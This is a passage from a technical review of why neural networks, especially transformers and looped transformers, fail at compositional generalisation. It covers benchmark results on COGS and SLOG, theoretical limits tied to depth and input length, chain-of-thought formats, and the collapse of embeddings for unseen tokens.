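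Adding layers has not helped, which counts against another possible explanation, that the transformers had too few layers to build a tree. Bruns reports that Petty and colleagues (2024) tried up to 32 layers on COGS and that the structural scores stayed near zero. In his own experiments with ReCOGS, transformers with two, three and four layers scored 20, 16 and 19 per cent on moved modifiers.

Bruns then asked what a transformer could do with hand-written rules. He wrote a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The program labels each word with its possible parts of speech and compares the sentence with 19 flat patterns, such as noun-verb-noun. It writes the formula one token at a time, repeating this process for each token. It doesn't build a tree or use a recursive rule for phrases inside phrases.

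This program got every lexical case in ReCOGS right, both depth cases up to depth twelve, and 92 per cent of the moved modifiers. It can handle depth because each new phrase or clause in these sentences comes at the end of the previous one, so the program can process them in order, one at a time. A perfect score on the depth cases is therefore not evidence that a system builds trees, and the claim that structural generalisation requires a parser is too strong for COGS. But because Bruns wrote the rules himself, his program shows only that a transformer can represent a solution, and whether training would find it remains open.

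### A modifier in a new place

To handle modifiers, the program needs a special rule to ignore any noun in a prepositional phrase when looking for a verb's agent or theme. Without this rule, it would take the noun nearest the verb, so in "The baby on a tray in the house screamed" it would label the house as the agent of "screamed".

Bruns found that trained transformers make this mistake. He looked at sentences with a single verb and a modified agent to its left, where the transformer had got exactly one part of the formula wrong. In 740 of 767 such errors, it had chosen the noun nearest the verb as the agent. On the sentence about the baby, T5 instead reuses the pattern for modified objects, so in its output the baby screams the tray.

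The failure on moved modifiers is not a failure of productivity, because "The cake on the table burned" has one level of nesting and the training set includes sentences with two. Yao and Koller add that these test sentences are no longer than the training sentences, so length cannot explain the failure either.

It is also not a failure of substitutivity if fillers are single words, since the training data has many nouns as subjects and many nouns with modifiers. Treating a whole phrase such as "the cake on the table" as a filler that moves from the object role to the subject role would again confuse substitution with depth.

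*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that moved modifiers are a separate problem. Its network has one cell for each content word, and all cells use the same learned rule to update themselves repeatedly from their immediate neighbours. The network starts from the word vectors of BERT, an existing language model, and ends by giving each position a grammatical type. On COGS it scored 100 per cent on all 18 lexical cases and on both depth cases, but zero on moved modifiers.

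That result comes from a single training run, and Wei scored the types instead of the formulas. The types also come from a grammar that he adapted to these benchmarks, so the network had more help than T5. These caveats don't weaken the main point that a system can pass every test of depth and every test of fillers and still fail completely on a new arrangement.

Wei's explanation is that in training, a modified noun phrase always comes after its verb. Whether this makes the test unfair is debatable. The training data fit the rule "any noun can have a modifier" and the rule "only objects can have modifiers" equally well. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that children hear some modified subjects, though far fewer than modified objects, and that nobody has tested whether people would generalise without hearing any.

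However, training on modifiers in a second position may not be enough to teach networks that modifiers can go anywhere. Bruns created sentences with modified recipients, such as "Emma gave the girl in the house a cake", and transformers got only 13 per cent of them right. When he added such sentences to the training set, accuracy on modified subjects was 22 per cent, about the same as before.

### More structures in SLOG

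COGS has only three structural cases, so it reveals little about which new structures are difficult. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) expanded these to 17. Six concern depth, four put a modifier in a new position, one changes which noun a relative clause is about, and six are questions beginning with words like "who" and "what".

SLOG also adds centre embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". This tests depth more strictly than the chains in COGS, because the reader has to return to each unfinished clause.

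The table compares T5 and LLaMA, a larger language model from 2023, with the AM parser and two systems by Wei. The second Wei system comes from *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026).

| | T5 | LLaMA | AM parser | Wei, learned rules | Wei, written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, depth 5–12 | 17% | 21% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Clauses, depth 5–12 | 5% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
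| Centre embedding, depth 5–12 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 100% | 99% |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 1% | 29% | 58% | 0% | 95% |
| Relative clause on subject | 0% | 30% | 56% | 5% | 52% |
| All 17 cases | 41% | 40% | 71% | 67% | 91% |

T5 and LLaMA are old models, and their scores do not show what current ones can do. Training can also reduce some of T5's weakness. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024), in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, first trained T5 to rearrange the structure of sentences. Two forms of this method raised its accuracy on centre embedding at depth five or more by 8 and 14 percentage points on a version of SLOG without variables.

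Wei's second system predicts a type for each word, then combines the types using 37 written rules. Each type specifies the side on which a word or phrase can combine with another. A phrase like "on the table" combines with a noun phrase to its left to form a larger noun phrase, and an intransitive verb like "burned" combines with a noun phrase to its left to form a sentence. Because "the cake on the table" has the same type as "the cake", "burned" can combine with either, so a modified subject needs no new rule.

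A system can do well on new depths and badly on new positions, or the reverse. With word vectors from the same version of BERT, the system with learned rules scored 100 per cent on deeply nested clauses and zero on modified subjects, while the one with written rules scored 18 and 93 per cent. The 18 per cent is an average over ten runs that varied widely, which suggests that a few runs succeeded and most failed. The written rules work at any depth, so the errors on nested clauses must come from the network's choice of types.

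A middling score in SLOG can also combine complete success on some structures with complete failure on others. Wei's system with learned rules scored 41 per cent on questions that contain modified nouns. When he sorted them by grammatical structure, it had correctly answered every question about a subject, such as "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", and every question in the passive. It had failed on every active question about an object, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?", so the 41 per cent was the share of questions of the kinds it could answer.

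### The best scores so far

Several systems have practically solved COGS. LeAR scores about 99 per cent, and a network by Qiu and colleagues (2021) scores 100 per cent after rounding. However, Qiu and colleagues used a grammar to generate extra training sentences, including more deeply nested ones. Yao and Koller report that the network still does not generalise to sentences nested more deeply than those in its enlarged training set, so its score is not evidence of productivity.

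The highest published score on SLOG appears to be 90.7 per cent, which Wei reported in July 2026 for his system with written rules. That result uses vectors from DeBERTa, a stronger language model than BERT; the same system scores 75.9 per cent with BERT. The stronger vectors helped most with depth, raising the score on deeply nested clauses from 18 to 65 per cent. But they lowered the score from 62 to 52 per cent on relative clauses that modify the subject, where Wei notes that every system is weak.

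## Why neural networks fail on deeper compositions

The hand-written program for ReCOGS showed that a transformer can represent at least some of the deep compositions that trained transformers get wrong. Some failures at greater depth come from the network's fixed number of layers, and some from which layers store what it learned. Others have little to do with depth, because deeper inputs are usually longer too, and a network can fail on a long input that needs only a single step.

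### Too few layers for the steps

To carry out `echo repeat reverse A B`, a network needs the result of `reverse` before it can apply `repeat`. Each layer of a transformer updates all positions at once, so no position can use a result that another position computes in the same layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the network can carry out in one pass.

Theorists usually study this limit with function composition. The input gives a starting element *a* and *k* functions, each written out as a table, and the network has to compute f_k(…f₂(f₁(a))…). It must look up *a* in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on. *Indexing* (2026) reports a proof that small transformers need *k* layers for a version of this task if each position can draw only on earlier positions, as in most language models. "Small" means that the number of parameters and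 the numerical precision grow more slowly than any power of the input length.

If every position can use information from every other, a number of layers proportional to log k is enough. The first layer can combine each table entry with the entry it points to in the next table, so that each entry covers two steps. Each entry covers four steps after the second layer and eight after the third.

Some alternatives to standard attention that need less compute have the same limit. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a small model with L − 1 ordinary attention layers cannot carry out an L-step composition, even with an enormous number of extra layers that use linear attention, one such alternative. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a similar limit for state-space models, which read the input in order and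 keep a compressed memory of it. According to the paper, this result applies only to compositional tasks into which function composition can be translated without extra resources or reordering the input.

A more general limit involves the complexity class TC⁰, the set of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and finite precision cannot solve anything outside TC⁰ in a single pass. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) gives two tasks that probably lie outside TC⁰: evaluating a nested formula of trues and falses, and tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. Placing these tasks outside TC⁰ rests on conjectures about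 circuits. Composition in general may also need a number of sequential steps proportional to its depth, but *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes this as an open conjecture.

These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, but the tests in COGS stop at depth twelve. Extra layers did not help there, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A network also has to learn to use its layers. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that transformers can represent many-step compositions surprisingly easily, but that training has repeatedly failed to find those solutions.

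### Longer inputs at the same depth

Applying `repeat` to a string of sixty letters is a composition of depth one. A transformer trained on strings of up to twenty letters may still fail at it because, as in SCAN, it was not trained on the later positions.

One remedy is to number the tokens in each training input from a random starting position. An input of 20 tokens might occupy positions 1 to 20 in one example and 107 to 126 in another. Every position vector then gets some training, although the network still never trains on two tokens further apart than its longest training input.

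*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used random offsets of this kind and found that transformers still generalised to longer inputs on some tasks but not others. To explain the difference, it used C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can imitate. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, and add, subtract and compare counts. The version for transformers with position encodings can also look a fixed distance back and recognise a repeating pattern of positions, such as every second one.

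For example, a C-RASP program can tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the counts. It can also check whether brackets of a single type match by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Such brackets can nest to any depth, so deep nesting does not always require many dependent steps. But no C-RASP program can determine whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s (parity), because C-RASP can compare counts but has no operation that tests whether a count is even.

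The main theorem of Huang and colleagues concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that can read up to n tokens and that compute the target function f correctly on every input of length n/2 or less. It picks one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, and it penalises attention that depends on distant positions. Call the chosen transformer Tₙ. If f has a C-RASP program, there is some length N₀ such that

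Tₙ(x) = f(x) for every n > N₀ and every input x of length at most n.

Once the training inputs are long enough, fitting them perfectly guarantees correct answers on inputs twice as long. The proof relies on the learner's bias towards simple transformers, which limits it to finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it when the training inputs reach that length. Because there are finitely many wrong algorithms, long enough training inputs rule out all of them.

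The theorem's exact condition covers slightly more functions than C-RASP. It requires that a single "Limit Transformer" can compute f at all lengths. This is an imaginary transformer with unlimited input length that can use positions only in the local and periodic ways described above. If no Limit Transformer can compute a function, the learner's solutions must become increasingly complex as inputs get longer.

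Copying illustrates the restriction on positions. A transformer can copy a string by finding the letter it has just written in the original and writing the next one. This works at any length if every letter is different. But in `A B A C`, `A` is followed once by `B` and once by `C`, so the network also needs to know which `A` it has reached. Huang and colleagues prove that a Limit Transformer cannot copy arbitrary strings. In an input of 2N symbols, the first half can pass only an amount of information proportional to log N to the second half, which is too little to reconstruct N arbitrary letters. They prove the same for adding numbers of any length. Duplicates may be one reason that the networks trained on PCFG SET had trouble with `repeat`, since any string that has already gone through `repeat` contains them.

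The theory predicted the experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, 13 have C-RASP programs, and the transformers generalised to the longer inputs on all 13 but failed on the other four. They also copied longer strings only when no symbol repeated. All of these tasks lie within TC⁰, so the fixed number of layers does not rule them out, and length therefore explains the failures better than depth does.

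The theorem does not give the value of N₀. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs must be for C-RASP tasks in general, even when the programs have only two layers. Bounds do exist for restricted versions of the language, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that two of these require at most exponentially many examples. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) relates the number of training examples to their length, but gives only growth rates, not realistic figures for particular models. Researchers can therefore often predict whether a task will extend to longer inputs, but not how much training it will take.

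### Chains of facts

Even with enough layers and a short input, a network may fail if a fact it needs is stored only in layers that the computation has already passed. For example, given the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", transformers tend to identify John Lennon in their early layers and then Yoko Ono in later ones. If a network has stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, it cannot retrieve that fact after identifying Lennon, because each layer has its own weights and the computation does not return to earlier layers.

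A recurrent-depth, or looped, transformer avoids this by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared looped transformers with ordinary ones, which they call vanilla transformers. Their basic model has a block f of four layers. It starts from the input embeddings h⁽⁰⁾ and computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

for R loops, so a model with R = 6 does the work of 24 layers with the weights of four. With R = 1 it is an ordinary four-layer transformer.

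In their depth experiment, Kohli and colleagues invented 200 entities and 10 relations, which give 2,000 single facts. A query is a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end of the chain without writing out any intermediate steps. They trained each model on single facts and two-step chains until it got 95 per cent of new two-step chains right, then added three-step chains, and so on.

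One model needed over 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four steps, but then fewer than 8,000 for each additional step up to 19. This suggests that the hard part was finding a rule it could apply repeatedly.

At test time, every looped model did badly on chains deeper than those in its training, as long as it used the same number of loops as in training. Extra loops changed that, but only for models trained with more than four. The table shows how far they got:

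| Loops in training | Deepest chains in training | Deepest chains solved with extra loops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Varied, 2 to 8 | 12 | 19 |
| 6 | 13 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 |

The first three rows are the fairest comparison because their training chains were equally deep. Varying the number of loops gave no advantage in those rows, but it allowed a model to learn deeper chains when Kohli and colleagues continued training.

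Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers often learned deeper chains than the four-layer model, but not as deep as looped models that used the same amount of computation. None of these ordinary transformers solved chains deeper than those in training.

The experiment largely separates depth from length. Each extra step adds one token to the query, so going from 12 steps to 19 adds only seven tokens, and the models had no position encodings that could be left untrained at longer lengths. The experiment also guards against a shortcut that misled Kohli and colleagues in an earlier version, where models trained on chains of up to 40 steps appeared to solve chains of 80. When the researchers replaced parts of the network's internal state with values from another example, they found that the answer depended almost entirely on the last few relations. In the final version, no relation leads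 from two different entities to the same one, so the model has to track the whole chain.

### Overthinking and when to stop

More loops help only up to a point. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the model's score for the correct entity and its score for the highest-scoring wrong one. The gap grew with each loop, reached a peak and then shrank, and with enough extra loops a model could get a question wrong after having reached the right answer. This is known as overthinking. The peak was lower for deeper chains, so a smaller drop was enough to make the answer wrong. The gap shrank more slowly in models trained with a varying number of loops.

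A model therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Kohli and colleagues stop it after loop t if

KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) < 0.01 and H(pₜ) < 3,

where pₜ is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers at that point. The first condition holds when the probabilities have hardly changed since the previous loop. An existing stopping rule used only this condition, and it often stopped too early, because the probabilities can stay almost the same while the model is still undecided. The second condition deals with this by requiring low entropy, which means that the probability is concentrated on a few answers. The combined rule gave better results and used more loops for deeper chains.

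The gains from looping also depend on the model's starting weights. Kohli and colleagues set some of these to zero, so that each loop initially left its input unchanged. With ordinary random starting weights, results varied widely across five runs of the same model. One run gained nothing from extra loops, and three got worse with too many.

### Composing facts for the first time

Kohli and colleagues' second experiment kept the depth at two and used 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. In training, most of the facts appeared both alone and in two-step chains, but 5 per cent appeared only alone. The test chains combined two facts from that 5 per cent.

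This is a test of substitutivity if we treat each fact as a filler. The model has learned to chain two facts and has learned each new fact, but it has never used the new facts in a chain. "Jump" in SCAN was a similar but harder case, because the word never appeared in a longer command during training, whereas the tokens for the entities and relations here can all appear in other chains.

The ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely at combining unfamiliar facts, and so did an eight-layer one, which scored zero however long it trained. Looping the four-layer block twice takes the same amount of computation as using eight separate layers, but it was enough for the model to start combining these facts. With four loops, the model learned to do so in about 2,000 passes through the data instead of 7,000. The looped model first memorised the training examples, then learned to answer new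 chains of familiar facts. It began to succeed with unfamiliar facts only once it was nearly perfect at those chains.

To find the cause, Kohli and colleagues read off the answer each layer would have given if it had been the last. With familiar facts, the eight-layer transformer found the intermediate entity in its earlier layers. With unfamiliar facts, it found that entity only from the seventh layer on and never found the final entity. Training had never used these facts as the second step of a chain, so nothing in training led the network to store them in later layers. In the looped model, the first loop finds the intermediate entity and the second looks up the next fact with the same weights.

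A single change to the architecture can therefore fix both failures at greater depth and failures to use a known item in a new role. Csordás and colleagues found a similar result on PCFG SET, where repeating one layer raised their transformer's scores on both longer instructions and new pairs of functions. But this does not make productivity and substitutivity the same ability. Two loops were enough to compose unfamiliar facts, while models trained with four or fewer loops gained no extra depth from further looping, although the two experiments used different data. Looping alone is also not sufficient, as the near-zero scores on new pairs of transformations in COGITAO showed.

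### Where looped transformers break down

How much looping helps a network handle deeper compositions depends heavily on the task. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained small looped transformers on three tasks: deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, evaluating nested true-or-false expressions, and working out a family relationship from shuffled sentences.

| Task | Depth in training | Greater depths, with enough loops |
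|---|---|---|
| Paths in a graph | 1–5 | 100% at 8, chance at 10 |
| Nested expressions | 1–8 | over 90% at 14 |
| Family relationships | 2–5 | at least 66% at 6 and 7, near chance by 9 |

In the graph task, each point could attend only to its direct neighbours, so information travelled one step per loop. A model with one loop too few could only guess, with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Beyond eight steps, more loops did not help, so the number of loops is evidently not the only limit on depth. A wider model, with more numbers per position, got 84 per cent of ten-step paths right, but no version solved twelve-step ones.

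Looping is not always necessary either. An ordinary transformer with a fixed number of layers scored 97 per cent on the deeper nested expressions, slightly better than the looped model's 95 per cent, though it had more than six times as many parameters. On eight-step paths, its accuracy fell to chance.

Chen's models also mark each loop with a learned vector, and the untrained vectors for loops beyond the number used in training could cause the same trouble as untrained position encodings. Chen replaced these vectors with zeros, new random values or the last trained vector. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point, so the untrained vectors do not explain the breakdown.

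In the graph task, looped models trained to give the right answer after every loop were 51 per cent accurate on ten-step paths, compared with 84 per cent for models trained only on the final answer. Chen infers that the models trained after every loop had learned to guess from clues such as how densely connected the graph was. After a single loop, they answered questions about twelve-step paths correctly 65 per cent of the time, even though a model cannot have any information about a path that long at that point.

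In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two kinds of looped transformer to find out why they eventually fail. One follows the design of Kohli and colleagues. As it works through a chain, each intermediate entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it. The model advances one or two positions per loop, so the number of loops need not equal the number of steps in the task. The other kind sets the number of loops according to the length of the input and keeps a single running result at the end of the input.

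Both designs had trained on chains of up to 11 steps and became less reliable on much deeper ones. In 29-step chains, the first design gave the correct intermediate entity an average peak probability of 0.98 at step 5, but 0.71 at step 16. An intermediate result can also remain correct but end up in a form that the next step can no longer use. After several more loops, Liang and colleagues could still read an entity from the network's internal state 97 per cent of the time, but the score for the next step had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding the average vector difference between newly computed and older results to that state raised the score to 0.70.

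Neither design showed much ability to correct its own errors. Errors therefore compound, as in the earlier calculation for PCFG SET, and they compound faster if the chance of an error rises with each step.

Liang and colleagues found that length also reduces accuracy independently of depth. When the second design read an input of 30 tokens, it got only 5.5 per cent of steps 12 to 19 right. Accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6 per cent when they replaced its running result with the one the same model had computed at the same loop from the first 20 tokens alone. The facts to look up were the same in both cases, so most of the errors came from the extra input rather than the depth of those steps.

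A correct answer to a deep problem does not prove that a model went through all the steps. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by a given factor, adds one, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed divisor. If the divisor is 10 and the last two factors are 5 and 2, the final result is 3 whatever came before, so a model can ignore the rest of the chain. Such shortcuts exist for composite divisors but not for primes. The first design extended to longer chains for several composite divisors but for none of the primes tested. The second succeeded with every composite divisor but only one prime, 11. Some of the apparent productivity of looped models may therefore be due to tasks in which the early steps do not affect the answer.

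### Writing out the intermediate steps

A model can also get around its fixed number of layers by writing down each intermediate result and reading it back. For `echo repeat reverse A B`, it would write `B A`, then `B A B A`, then `B A B A A`. Each step applies only one operation, and the model runs all its layers again for each token it writes. Language models do something similar when they reason in words before answering, which is known as chain of thought.

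In principle, writing out intermediate steps removes the limit set by a transformer's fixed number of layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* cites a proof that such a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes T intermediate steps. But the number of steps has to grow with the problem. *Indexing* reports that if each attention head can attend to only one position at a time, a one-layer transformer of any size needs exactly k steps to compose k functions.

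Writing out the steps thus turns a deep problem into a long one, and the difficulties with length return. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a transformer's written steps use a fixed set of symbols and follow a C-RASP program, the whole procedure can solve only problems in TC⁰. On problems outside TC⁰, the idealised learner must sometimes fail when the steps run far enough beyond those in training. A transformer can carry out such computations with weights set by hand, but it apparently cannot learn them from short examples in a way that reliably extends to long ones.

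The format of the steps makes a large difference, even for problems within TC⁰. No C-RASP program can compute parity directly, but one can do so by writing out steps. To decide whether 1101 has an even number of 1s, the model writes "even", "odd", "even", "odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. It only has to look at the previous word to choose the next one, and compare two counts to know when to stop. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 30 symbols. Models trained with this format could handle inputs twice as long, but those trained with a more obvious format could not.

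Two further changes help with harder problems. The first is to give each item its own label, which Kraus and colleagues call a signpost. Writing `A 1 B 2 A 3 C 4` instead of `A B A C` distinguishes the two As, which solves the copying problem. The second is to record changes instead of values. If a trace records only a switch's values, such as "on", "off", "on", the model has to find the latest entry, and C-RASP has no general way to do that. If the trace records each change, the model can compare how often the switch went on with how often it went off.

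Kraus and colleagues proved that with unlimited signposts and steps in this format, the idealised learner can extend any computation to longer inputs. In their experiments on rearranging five objects, transformers generalised to about 1.7 times the training length with signposts alone, and recording changes as well improved the results further. They add that the "changes" can be hard to identify in a real problem, where nobody has specified the computation in advance.

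Written steps also use memory, because the model stores keys and values for every token it writes. Chen measured this on a 24-layer model and found that storing them for 64 tokens of reasoning took two to three times as much memory as the whole looped block, whose memory use stays the same however many times it runs.

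## Why neural networks fail on new objects in a known role

A network that can handle `repeat reverse A B` but not `repeat reverse Q Z` has enough layers for the task, and the input length is familiar. The failure must come from what it did or didn't learn about `Q` and `Z`. The cause depends on how much information the training data contained about the new item. The item may be a symbol that never appeared in training, a word that appeared only on its own, or an object that shares only a label with the rest of its type.

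### Recognising patterns in unseen symbols

Some tasks require no knowledge of the symbols themselves. A network that has learned to label AA and BB as "same" and AB and BA as "different" should be able to label CC and CD, even if C and D never appeared in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi et al., 2023) calls these template tasks. A template is a string of placeholders, such as αα or αβ. Each example replaces different placeholders with different symbols, and the label depends only on the template.

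Multilayer perceptrons provably cannot learn to tell pairs of identical symbols, such as AA, from pairs of different symbols, such as AB, when the symbols are new, however much training data they get. If C never appeared in training, CC has no symbol in common with any training example, so to a perceptron it is no more similar to AA than to AB. A transformer has an advantage because attention compares the tokens of an input with one another. Two copies of a symbol match whatever the symbol is, so CC produces the same pattern of matches as AA.

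For a very wide one-layer transformer that trains only its last layer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed chance of failure and C is a constant that depends on the task. The variety of the symbols, ρ, is one divided by the highest chance that any one symbol appears in an example of a given template. If 100 equally common symbols fill two placeholders, each appears in 2 per cent of examples and ρ is 50. More examples with the same few symbols shrink only the first term, so the guarantee requires variety as well as quantity.

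*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) shows that a single number for variety does not capture accidental overlaps between examples. The paper splits a trained classifier's score for a new string into the score it would give based on the template alone and an error caused by these overlaps. For instance, if AB and AC are both in the training set, the classifier may partly associate their label with the letter A. The answer is correct as long as the error is too small to reverse the template's score.

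With 100 symbols, two "same" examples overlap 1 per cent of the time, a "same" and a "different" example 2 per cent, and two "different" examples about 4 per cent. The pattern of overlaps can also change while all symbols stay equally common. For example, a training set might always pair A with B, or give A many partners. Guan and Bradic show that such differences can affect generalisation even when ρ is the same. Both theories treat most of the network as fixed, so they are better at explaining how a transformer can succeed than at predicting how much data a fully trained one needs.

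### Copying an unseen symbol

In the string language, the network has to write `Q` and `Z` in its answer rather than just give a label. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that transformers struggle even with the simplest version of this task, in which a network learns to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, and then has to answer D with D.

They proved that in a network with only an attention layer, the first steps of training barely change what the network does with D if the embeddings are large. Each step adjusts the weights along the directions of the training symbols' embeddings. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so D's embedding is nearly perpendicular to those directions. Larger embeddings make the problem worse.

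One proposed remedy adds a single trainable number, b, to each attention head. A head normally multiplies an embedding by learned matrices before passing it on. With the remedy, it also adds b times the original embedding. Because this added term works the same way for every symbol, what the network learns about copying A, B and C also applies to D.

Adding a similar term to the part of the head that matches tokens cut the data needed for template tasks to about a tenth. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also added both terms to GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million parameters. The terms added only 288 parameters and made the model slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text.

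### Why unseen symbols become alike

Making copying easy is not enough when a problem contains several unseen symbols, because the network also has to tell them apart. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that training makes this difficult because it causes the output vectors of unseen tokens to converge until they are nearly identical.

A transformer chooses its next token by comparing its final internal vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. Training only lowers the score of a token that is never the right answer, which pushes the output vectors of all unseen tokens in much the same direction. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, gradually removes the random initial differences between these vectors. Many transformers use the same vectors for input and output, so the unseen tokens also become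 hard to distinguish when they appear in the input.

Lazić and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart two such vectors can stay. If neither token i nor token j is ever the correct output, one step of gradient descent changes their output vectors from Wᵢ and Wⱼ to Wᵢ′ and Wⱼ′, with

‖Wⱼ′ − Wᵢ′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) ‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖.

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, η the learning rate, r the maximum length of the final internal vector, and p the highest probability the network gives either token on any training example. The distance shrinks whenever r²p is less than λ. Most transformers rescale their internal vectors to a standard size, which limits r, and p approaches zero as the network learns that these tokens are never correct.

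Suppose λ is 0.1, η is 0.01 and p is close enough to zero to ignore. Each step then multiplies the distance by at most 0.999. After 1,000 steps, at most 37 per cent of the distance remains, and after 5,000 steps, less than 1 per cent. But if the final vector has 1,024 numbers of typical size one, r² is about 1,024, and the formula guarantees shrinkage only when p is below about 0.0001.

The formula is about distance, and two vectors can get closer together because both are shrinking towards zero. Lazić and colleagues therefore also compared directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. By this measure, unseen tokens were much more alike than seen ones.

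These measurements came from networks trained with AdamW, a more complex method than the one in the proof. The vectors collapsed even without weight decay, where the formula predicts no shrinkage. One likely reason is that AdamW rescales its updates, so even very small gradients can move a vector a long way if they keep pointing in the same direction.

An experiment on word learning also points to the embeddings as the cause. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), a transformer's internal vectors for nouns missing from training had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with one another, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. Replacing the untrained embeddings with those of trained nouns lowered the similarity to 0.735. The rest of the network could therefore distinguish nouns if their embeddings were distinct.

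### Logic problems with new symbols

Lazić and colleagues tested how this affects reasoning by training small transformers on logic problems. Given the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, for example, the network has to decide whether B is true. It writes out each step of its reasoning, so it must copy symbols from the problem. Each problem used 5 to 20 symbols, drawn from a set of 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600. The researchers kept another 100 symbols out of training and used them in the test, either for the query alone or for every symbol in the problem.

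Every version of the network did well with familiar symbols. The standard transformer failed when even one symbol was unseen, because it had learned never to write that symbol. In one example, the rule was that "enchanting" implied the unseen symbol, but the network wrote that "enchanting" implied "perfect" and continued its reasoning from that mistake. Most of its wrong answers were "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

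The researchers then adapted the remedy of Boix-Adserà and colleagues to larger networks by adding copying heads, which are attention heads that pass the input's original embeddings directly to the output stage. When only one symbol was unseen, networks trained with 600 or 2,400 symbols learned to copy it early on but later lost the ability, and only those trained with 9,600 kept it. When every symbol was unseen, copying heads alone failed no matter how many symbols the training set had.

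Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values prevents the collapse, since random vectors are easy to tell apart. With frozen embeddings, all the networks could generalise to unseen symbols, and copying heads improved their accuracy or reduced the variety they needed. Resetting the embeddings to new random values every 100 steps also worked if the network had copying heads, enough training symbols or both.

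When they were reset only during the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps, the standard transformer lost its ability to generalise once the resets stopped. With copying heads, it kept this ability except with the smallest set of symbols, even though the unseen vectors drifted back to a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Lazić and colleagues suggest that the copying heads had learned to focus sharply enough to tell these vectors apart. Similar vectors make the task harder, but a network can sometimes still solve it.

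Neither freezing nor constant resetting is practical for a general language model, which needs its embeddings to store information about words. Small language models with frozen embeddings were considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. Freezing or resetting only the embeddings of the logic symbols also worked less well than freezing or resetting all embeddings, and this result is unexplained.

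Language models rarely receive an unseen token, because they split unfamiliar words into familiar pieces. This avoids the collapse but causes other problems. In a preliminary study, Lazić and colleagues built symbols from several letters that had all appeared in training. The networks handled new symbols of familiar lengths well, but did worse if a symbol was even one letter longer than those in training, and sometimes cut it short. Networks trained on symbols of four or five letters also had more trouble when two longer symbols began with the same letters.

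### Unused tokens in Gemma 3

The developers of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models left 99 tokens unused so that others could give them meanings. Lazić and colleagues compared the embeddings of these tokens with those of 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens.

| Gemma 3 model (parameters) | Average similarity, unused tokens | Average similarity, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.09 |
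| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The unused tokens are more alike in every model, but far less so in the larger ones, which also have longer embeddings.

Lazić and colleagues then trained the smallest model on logic problems, using different kinds of token as symbols. The model reached about 90 per cent accuracy within 500 steps when the symbols were adjectives or letters, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens. They suggest that the collapse may explain the slower learning. But the comparison doesn't isolate the collapse, because the model had already learned a great deal about adjectives and letters. Giving the unused tokens new random embeddings before training would be a better control.

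### Words seen only on their own

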